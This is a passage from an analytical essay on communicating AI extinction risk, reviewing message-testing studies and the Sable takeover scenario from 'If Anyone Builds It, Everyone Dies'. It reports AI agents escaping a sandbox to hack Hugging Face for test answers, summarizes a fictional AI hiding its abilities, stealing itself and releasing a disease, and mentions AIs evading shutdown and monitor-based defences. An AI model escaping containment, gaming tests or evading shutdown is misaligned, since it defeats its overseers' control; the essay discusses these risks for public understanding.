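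Both kinds of story increased concern, but the stories about a single victim increased it more. The difference was small, with a coefficient of 0.06, though statistically significant. To explain it, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through some intermediate step. They considered how vivid the story seemed and how much control people felt there was over the risk. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06, and the remainder was not statistically significant. Perceived control accounted for almost nothing. (A figure caption in the summary has the single-victim stories as the less vivid ones. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts the text and would make the analysis hard to understand.)

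Perceived control can explain part of the effect only if the type of story changes how controllable the risk seems and that perception then changes how concerned people are. If either link is missing, the estimate comes out near zero. The single-victim stories could therefore have made the dangers look easier to control without reducing anyone's concern, so the result doesn't quite show that people who warn about AI can use vivid stories to raise concern without making the danger seem controllable. The analysis also depends on correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to find a story vivid, and someone who is already worried may picture the story more clearly.

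A bigger limitation is that both versions of each story were about the same danger. Ward's team varied the kind of victim, whereas the whack-a-mole problem concerns what happens when a speaker names a pathway. No group read a general warning that named no particular danger, and the researchers didn't offer anyone a patch. The study therefore bears only indirectly on the problem, though it does suggest that a speaker who avoids concrete stories gives up a small but real gain in concern.

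The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only hypothetical one, since the others came from news reports. So people can respond to a danger that hasn't happened. A reader might well have thought that AI companies should stop their systems from designing nerve agents, but the study didn't ask about remedies.

One commenter on *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to the risk of extinction from highly advanced AI. The commenter wrote that making that danger too specific "seems to have backfire effects". This is only an impression, but it matches the experience behind the *Communication Guide*.

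### Short arguments and their rebuttals

In 2024 the research project AI Impacts ran four informal polls of about 570 members of the American public in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or become substantially disempowered. Then they read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again.

The arguments changed people's estimates very little. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points, and some of the changes were probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it's hard to set a slider to the same number twice.

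One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was worded as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but argued only that AI could contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising estimates. They may have found it a convincing argument about music. A high rating for a message is therefore not good evidence that it makes anyone more worried.

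The first poll, of 40 people, is the most relevant to the whack-a-mole problem because it showed counterarguments beneath each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose slightly overall. The pollsters think the counterarguments made the difference. That would fit support theory, which predicts that spelling out the ways a danger could fail to happen makes it seem less likely. But AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see the counterarguments, and the first poll was very small. A counterargument is also broader than a patch, because it can deny that an AI would be dangerous at all.

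The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people misusing powerful tools. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent did less well. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, possibly because it implied that experts put the chance at around 5%, lower than many participants' own estimates.

People's estimates moved further at a public event where the speaker could answer the rebuttals. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human values. The audience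 asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, and those who knew least about the subject beforehand moved the most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
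|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people, so this result doesn't establish much.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before it began, their median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey, so the results exclude anyone who was unimpressed and left early. There was no comparison group. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, which Kestin had moderated. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to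 report a higher number straight after the event, even anonymously.

The survey also can't show whether the audience thought the danger was easy to prevent, because they were told to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. That assumption is sensible for asking about the underlying danger, but it excludes most of the remedies a listener might propose.

### Extinction as a campaign message

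Campaigners need people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take action on AI, such as signing a petition. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

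Jobs were the strongest theme, children were also a very strong one, and weapons of mass destruction were a moderately strong one. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method ranks messages against each other, so a message that comes last may still worry people. The paper cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs, because it's clearer what that petition would achieve.

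Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about existential risk. This may be a point in favour of naming a pathway, but the two themes differ in many other ways. People already know about such weapons, and Trippenbach and his co-authors think current worries about global security probably raised the scores. The result for one mental health message also suggests that being concrete and personal isn't enough. It read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," and scored so low that it pulled down the average for its whole theme. Ward's results might have led one to expect a single victim's story to do better, although Ward measured concern and this test measured willingness to act.

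Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and they argue from the start of their paper for mobilizing the public to demand policies against AI risk. They chose the messages, and their result supports the campaign strategy they recommend. But they take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. Still, three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and someone else might write better ones.

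Academic research with a larger sample had similar results. According to SciTechDaily, political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments in which they showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others were about present harms or about benefits. Participants were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes.

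Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about everyday harms to obtain rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests before a model's release, independent audits and legal liability. But they warn that such a campaign could stop at measures like parental controls, which might "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity". A speaker who talks about jobs or children instead of bioweapons could therefore still face a version of the whack-a-mole problem.

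The ranking may also be out of date, since Trippenbach's team collected its data in October 2025. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi quotes more recent figures from the pollster David Shor, in which 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Respondents only had to think that AI could pose a threat, which is a weak claim, but it no longer looks as if most of the public rejects the idea of extinction.

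### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work. According to the interviewer in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the agents were looking for solutions to the problems in their test and other hints for doing well.

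The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk that summer in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers groups held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a script.

The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The full extent of the Hugging Face incident became known before the August groups met, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that they no longer dismissed future catastrophes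 as fearmongering.

True stories might work because they require less trust than a warning from an executive, who listeners may suspect is advertising how powerful his product is. The stories also answer the objection that an AI is only a program on a computer, because the programs in them got out of the computers they were supposed to stay in.

But these were focus groups without a control group, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The script also changed in other ways. The August version included an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing. Either change might have made the rest more believable. People in a focus group also hear each other's reactions, so a few horrified participants can influence the others.

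Engagious doesn't disclose who paid for the research. The purpose was evidently to find a persuasive case for regulation, since Engagious contrasts a "pro-safety" script with an "opposition" script in its summary and recommends a narrative for the first. Engagious also says that the opposition script contained many weak arguments, so a better one might have made the pro-safety script look less impressive.

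The participants' views on policy are particularly interesting. In July they supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off their AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
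- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centres.

Conservatives were more willing to accept measures like these than "more regulation" in general. If that is typical, a speaker may not need to convince people of the general risk before they support measures that reduce it. Testing and incident reporting would help against many pathways to harm, including some that nobody has described. The kill switch is less dependable because it would be useless once people had lost control of an AI.

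Engagious doesn't report whether anyone thought the incident had an easy fix, such as a stronger sandbox. The reactions it reports are mostly doubts about whether defences would work. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did. These few remarks support only a guess, but a real failure by a leading AI company may make defence look harder than a made-up scenario does, because the company presumably thought its sandbox was good enough.

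Mounk asked Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, why the incident didn't worry him more. Kaplan called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that owes its popularity to science fiction, and compared it to the chance of hostile aliens landing tomorrow. He rejects the general argument, so his reply isn't an example of the whack-a-mole problem. But he also named biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real existential risks, treating them as separate from AI even though people fear AI might act through them.

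A conversation closer to the whack-a-mole problem took place at a picnic about AI risk, described in Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026). Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem and thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. Elliot Callender, who organizes protests, strongly disagreed. He expects a superhuman AI to break out once, "and then it's game over". Gunasekaran also supported international cooperation to slow the race to build AI, so she evidently didn't think better cybersecurity was enough. But the people at this picnic had already thought a great deal about AI, and someone new to the subject might suggest better cybersecurity and stop there.

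### A missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies whether people hear a named pathway and then measures how easy they think defence would be. Related work tests other things. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had one group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, but mainly to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

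The best available evidence on specific detail comes from studies of science funding and satellites. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist doctor. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Comparison groups read an expert's account of the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

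Writing the story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) Writing the story also raised support for action more than reading the account did, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, perhaps because more people had already made up their minds about science funding.

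The participants' comments show that specific details can make a scenario less believable. The 14-month wait ranked second both among the things people said had worked and among the things they said hadn't. It helped some of them imagine the consequences, while others thought no hospital would make a seriously ill patient wait that long. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that specificity made the scenarios "vivid, but also contestable". These complaints didn't cancel the benefit, since they were more common in the satellite experiment, where support rose more.

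An AI pathway probably has the same weakness, as Yudkowsky's molecular machines scenario illustrates. But the As-If Machine experiments are evidence only about disbelief, not about whether people think a danger is easy to prevent.

The experiments also show that a story can describe harm vividly without explaining how it happened. About one in six complaints about the satellite stories was that they portrayed a disrupted life without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could have prevented it. Such a story gives a listener fewer steps to propose fixes for, but it doesn't answer the question "how would it do that?"

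The whack-a-mole problem wouldn't be difficult to test directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear the general argument alone, the argument with one pathway, or the argument with the pathway and a patch for it. Everyone would then estimate the general risk and say how hard it would be to prevent. The target sample in the As-If Machine experiments was about 300 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting changes as small as those in the AI Impacts polls would probably require many more people.

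The researchers would have to interpret a fall in the estimates carefully. In an invented example, people who hear only the general argument put the risk at 20%, those who also hear about mail-order DNA put it at 30%, and those who hear about DNA screening as well put it at 20%. The patch would then have removed only the worry that the story had added, and nobody would have made the mistake that speakers complain about. An estimate of 12% from the third group would be more suspicious, but a good patch should lower the risk somewhat. The researchers could check by asking the first group, after they had given their estimates, how much of the danger comes from mail-order DNA. If the answer were a tenth, a perfect patch would reduce 20% to 18%, assuming that the AI didn't switch to another pathway. A fall to 12% would mean that people thought the patch blocked other pathways too.

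## The story of Sable and other ways of presenting a pathway

Yudkowsky and Soares divide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) into three parts. The first makes the general argument, the second presents a pathway as one detailed story about an AI called Sable, and the third calls for an international ban on work towards superintelligence. The authors insist that the details of the story are not the argument. Reviews of the book give some idea of whether readers can separate the story from the argument.

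### What happens in the story

A company called Galvanic trains Sable in the near future. Sable thinks better the more machines it runs on, and it reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of English. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics problems. According to the extracts in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that much. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using tricks that worked on earlier models, but Sable's thinking drifts into concepts that the tricks don't catch. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but decides not to because a proof would attract attention.

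Scott Alexander summarizes the rest in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Copies of Sable steal the program and enough cryptocurrency to rent computers to run it. Sable recruits people, some of whom think it is their boyfriend. It can't kill everyone yet because it needs people to keep the electricity on, so it releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but later causes cancer. People then give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone. Humanity dies, perhaps only because the waste heat from Sable's factories boils the oceans.

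### How Yudkowsky and Soares frame it

*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says the scenario "isn't a prediction". Like the DNA story, it becomes less likely with every added detail. Yudkowsky and Soares think the ending is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it.

*Why did you pick this setup?* explains the choice of plot. Yudkowsky and Soares set the story in the near future because that is easier to write about, not because they are sure superintelligence will arrive soon. They also sketch three other openings. In one, AI stalls for years until somebody finds a better method. In another, there is no breakthrough, and people keep patching AI systems that do slightly the wrong thing until, on an otherwise ordinary day, the systems could win if they acted together. The real future will probably contain odd details that readers would refuse to believe, just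 as someone in 1925 might have rejected an accurate account of social media. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

They think ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing than one, but they had no room for them. They also warn in *Are you just pessimistic?* against weighing gloomy stories against happy ones. Suppose someone predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the prediction would still be absurd because it is so specific.

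This is a good argument, but it also applies to a hundred stories about Sable, which could all end in ruin because their writers wanted them to. The argument depends on whether a good future is as narrow a target as eight purple whales. A critic could object that many people are trying to bring about a good future, while nobody is trying to bring about purple whales. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that those people won't be in control after superintelligence. That claim belongs to their general argument, which they agree the first part of the book has to establish.

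### What reviewers argued with

Alexander, who had worked on *AI 2027*, argued with the details of the Sable story. He prefers the duller plot of *AI 2027*, in which companies hand over control gradually because it makes economic sense. He thinks each twist in the Sable story gives readers another chance to find it crazy. He objects most to the invention that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more machines. It lets one AI turn dangerous suddenly, whereas he expects many AIs to improve over several years. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares should spend more time justifying the invention if they think it is likely, and if they don't, he wonders why they included it "besides to rig the game in their favor". He still recommends the book to ordinary readers.

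Clara Collier is less forgiving in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk. "Details matter," she writes, because slightly different stories of takeover call for different policies. People get only one chance to make an AI safe if it jumps far ahead of everyone, but many chances to catch AIs misbehaving if several improve gradually. She complains that the book assumes the jump and barely defends it. Yudkowsky has replied that his arguments don't depend on a jump. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends the book too, though it agrees with her that details matter.

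A detail in the story can be incidental or can carry part of the general argument. The molecular machines in the ending are incidental. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page on the book's website, calls the technologies speculative and says the exact ones are hard to predict. If Collier is right, the sudden jump is part of the general argument, so a reader who rejects it has an objection to that argument as well as to the story.

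80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduces a retelling of the story by AI in Context, a team that makes videos for the careers charity. The retelling replaces the single giant mind with many copies of something more like a present-day chatbot, reasoning in words. AI in Context concludes that better versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. The retelling usefully shows that the plot doesn't need some of its invented details, but AI in Context also chose the ending, so the retelling doesn't show that events would turn out that way.

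Of the reviewers, Jakub Kraus (2025) responded most like a listener with a patch. His review for the legal and security site Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, goes through the obstacles Sable faces and finds "many opportunities to make it harder for an AI to take over the world". Researchers could take warning signs more seriously, companies could guard their models better, and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap AI systems could read everything a more advanced one writes and look for signs of a plot. Kraus also finds it implausible that a plague could last for years without anybody suspecting an AI. But he doesn't treat the patches as a solution. He thinks it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory", and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

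Other reviews say little about Sable. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* disputes the general claim that superintelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. It argues that the physicists who designed the atomic bomb were cleverer than Roosevelt and Truman but never threatened to replace them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is true. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, attacks the framing, complaining that the book devotes one of its three parts to fiction when it ought to be full of evidence, and that it offers no theory that data could refute.

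None of these reviewers argued that because people could stop Sable, they could stop any superintelligence. This is mildly encouraging, but the reviewers had access to the general argument and the caveats, and several had followed the subject for years. Someone who hears only the plot from a friend may well react differently.

### Seven ways to present the danger

A speaker can't tell the story of Sable in two minutes. The samples below are invented, and most use mail-order DNA to make them easy to compare.

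| Presentation | Sample |
|---|---|
| No pathway | "You can't say which moves a chess champion would use to beat you. You can still be sure you would lose." |
| One pathway with a caveat | "It might order dangerous DNA by mail. That's only an example, and it would probably think of something better." |
| Several pathways | "It might order dangerous DNA, cripple the power grid or talk a government into giving it an army. The same defence won't stop all three." |
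| A pathway with its patch | "It might order dangerous DNA, so the companies should check every order. But those checks do nothing to protect the power grid." |
| A real incident | "In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and hacked another company. They were far from superintelligent." |
| An invitation | "Suppose every DNA company checks its orders. If you were the AI, what would you try next?" |
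| A fractal argument | "Almost everything we depend on is connected to the internet, or to people who are. It's easier not to build a superintelligence than to protect all of it." |

**No pathway.** The chess comparison includes no specific step that the listener could propose a way to block, and its claim about chess is hard to dispute. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, calculates a chance of about 1 in 24,000 of beating Magnus Carlsen, and rates the program Stockfish almost 700 points above Carlsen. But Understanding AI points out that chess players start with equal pieces and see the whole board, while a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than any government. A person can also get roughly even odds against a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. The comparison also involves a known goal, since the novice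 knows that the champion wants to win, while nobody knows what a superintelligence would want.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better comparison for someone who objects that life isn't a board game. They expect a superintelligence to confront us with technology we didn't know was possible, as the Spanish confronted the Aztecs with guns. Transformer's *Book Review* praises this passage, though it finds the book a chore to read. The comparison still isn't perfect, because the Spanish owed much of their victory to smallpox and local allies.

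Another comparison, which doesn't involve a contest, is between possible minds and places. People can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and radiation, and nearly everywhere in the universe would kill them without malice. If minds could vary as widely as places do, few would happen to want a world that suits us. This comparison may appeal to readers of a science blog, while an audience that distrusts big technology companies would probably respond better to a description of AI as the next environmental disaster. Both arguments explain why an AI might harm us, but they don't help a listener who asked how it would do so.

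A speaker can present **one pathway with a caveat**, as Yudkowsky did with the DNA order in 2008 and as he and Soares do at much greater length with Sable. This gives the listener something to picture without the speaker claiming to know the future. In a book the caveat can run to several pages, but an editor will cut it first from a thirty-second clip. Even when people hear the caveat, it may not do enough, judging by the warning about missing causes in the car experiment.

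**Several pathways.** Karnofsky used this approach when he listed different ways for AIs to get around a server shutdown. Giving several pathways makes people less likely to mistake one story for the whole danger, though the drug advertisements suggest that the list shouldn't be padded with weak examples. The pathways should also need different defences. An AI ordering DNA from one company and an AI ordering it from another should count as one pathway, because a listener could propose the same fix for both.

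When describing a pathway, a speaker can bring up the obvious defence before the listener does and explain its limits. The book's website does this for DNA screening and computer security. On computer security, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* grants that AI could find and fix many superficial flaws, but argues that an AI able to close every security gap on the internet would almost surely be dangerous itself.

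Research on other subjects provides some evidence for this method. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments on two-sided messages, which mention the opposing case as well as the speaker's own. On average, messages that raised an objection and answered it were somewhat more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while those that raised it without answering it were somewhat less persuasive. If this holds for AI, a speaker who says that screening is a good idea should also say what it leaves open. The carbon tax study, in which some people learned how little the nudge would achieve, also suggests this.

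The drawback is that the speaker has to know the patch well. "Screening wouldn't stop it" is a poor answer to someone who knows more about screening than the speaker does. Careless editing also harms this presentation the most, because a clip that keeps only the first sentence promotes the patch.

**A real incident.** Nobody can dismiss an event that happened as science fiction. The Hugging Face incident seemed to work well in the August focus groups. But real incidents have so far been much smaller than the catastrophe people are warning about, and each has its own cause that somebody can fix. AI in Context's first two videos were a scenario about superintelligence and an account of xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler. According to 80,000 Hours, when the team planned a third, it realized that it had been circling the main argument "without hitting it head-on".

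A speaker can also invite skeptics to write their own scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares encourage readers who don't believe their story to write an equally detailed one in which everything goes well. They predict that such a story will depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Kokotajlo gave Buterin a similar challenge. Listeners who find the flaw in their own fix learn more than if the speaker had pointed it out, and they can't complain that the speaker made it up.

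However, nobody seems to have tested this on listeners who doubt AI risk, and it could easily go wrong. Someone who tries for a minute to get past DNA screening and fails may conclude that it can't be done. Even if he succeeds, he may just suggest a second patch. The invitation works best as a real question, so the speaker has to be ready for a good answer.

**A fractal argument** tries to solve the problem of short clips by making the case in every sentence, so that an editor can cut anywhere and still leave an argument. It is difficult to write and so repetitive that it can sound like a politician avoiding a question. A sentence that must stand alone also has no room for evidence. For example, "The more we protect one system, the more an AI will find ways around it" sounds complete but assumes displacement, which isn't inevitable. There appear to be no experiments on fractal arguments.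 A speaker could instead make several ordinary arguments in many places and accept that people will misquote some of them.

### "Then screen the DNA orders"

Suppose a speaker has used the mail-order example, and the listener answers, "Then screen the DNA orders." The speaker can reply in at least three ways.

The first grants the patch and asks what it leaves:

> "Yes, they should, and there's still no law that makes every company do it. But suppose they all did it perfectly. How much of the danger do you think would be left?"

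Here the speaker rightly concedes the listener's point about screening and loses nothing by doing so. The reply also corrects the common belief that screening is already in place. IFP reports that its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome sent to their shared office with "zero questions". The speaker concedes more by asking the question, because the answer may be "not much". If the listener says that half the danger would remain, they already agree that the patch isn't enough.

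The second reply adds another pathway:

> "It could cripple the power grid instead, and it wouldn't need any DNA for that."

With this reply, the speaker tacitly concedes the DNA pathway and accepts that the argument is now about whether each pathway has a defence. The listener can answer with a patch for the grid, and the speaker then needs another pathway. The speaker also implies, perhaps without noticing, that attacking the grid is about as easy and as deadly as a plague. If it is harder or less deadly, screening has reduced the risk by the difference. Still, this is the right reply to someone who honestly can't think of another way for an AI to do great harm, because one good example shows that there is more than one pathway.

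The third reply returns to the general argument:

> "The DNA was only an example. Companies are trying to build something much smarter than we are, and they don't know how to make it want what we want."

Here the speaker concedes that the example wasn't the reason for the warning. A listener may fairly ask why the speaker used it, and a listener who wanted to know how a computer program could hurt anybody still doesn't know. But some listeners propose patches when their real doubt is about something else. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares begins with the general argument and then offers five questions that people might want answered next. Only one of them, how AIs would kill us, calls for a pathway; the others include whether AIs can get smarter and why they would want strange things.

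It therefore makes sense to start with the first reply, because the listener's answer shows which of the others is needed. If he says "almost none, DNA was the only way it could hurt us", he needs another pathway, but if he says "almost none, because it wouldn't want to hurt us anyway", he needs the general argument, since a story about the power grid wouldn't address his objection.

Sometimes the patch really does close the pathway. Suppose the conversation is about an AI only a little more capable than today's, and every supplier in the world has started checking its orders carefully. The honest reply is then something like this:

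> "You're right, that would stop it. I'm less worried than I was, and I shouldn't use that example again."

The speaker may add that other dangers remain, but only after working out how much the patch has reduced the danger. If the closed pathway was most of the danger, as with the 30% pathway in the earlier arithmetic, the speaker should say that most of the danger has gone. Finding another story just to keep the listener worried would be dishonest. If closing the pathway makes no difference to the speaker's estimate, the listener deserves to hear that too, because the pathway they have been discussing was never the speaker's reason for worrying. Speakers can check this by asking themselves, before they mention DNA, whether perfect screening would make them feel any safer.

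### What a speaker shouldn't say

Nielsen's paradox about publishing dangerous details has no perfect solution, but some details are more dangerous than others. An account can describe what a plague would do to a town, or which companies don't have to check their customers, without explaining how to make the disease. The Sable story, for example, vividly describes the consequences of an imaginary virus.

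Even describing a gap in a defence can help attackers. IFP's parcel shows them, as well as the public and lawmakers, that screening is incomplete. Telling the public is easier to justify when the weakness is already widely known and people can do something about it. Computer security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw before they publish it, and people who find holes in DNA screening could do the same. Inviting a large audience to beat a patch needs particular care, because somebody might give a good answer. It is safer to ask "What kind of thing would you try?" than "How exactly would you do it?"

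The other problem is persuading people with a story that the teller thinks is unlikely. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of the story's ending, but they think any particular path to it, including Sable's, is very unlikely.

Using one specific story to illustrate a broader danger isn't deceptive in itself. A fire drill also imagines a fire in a particular place, though a real one may start elsewhere. But the story may persuade people for a bad reason, because the conjunction fallacy can make a detailed story seem more likely than a general claim, as Yudkowsky well knows. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the story only helps people feel a danger for which they have argued separately. This is a reasonable defence if the separate argument is good and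 the audience hears it, but not for a speaker who tells the story without the argument.

The best safeguard is for the speaker to give one probability for the story and another for the general risk. Someone might say, "I doubt it will happen like this, but I think there's about a one-in-ten chance that it ends this badly." Listeners can then disagree with the one-in-ten estimate instead of the plot. An editor can still cut the sentence, but putting the doubt and the warning together makes it harder to keep only the warning.
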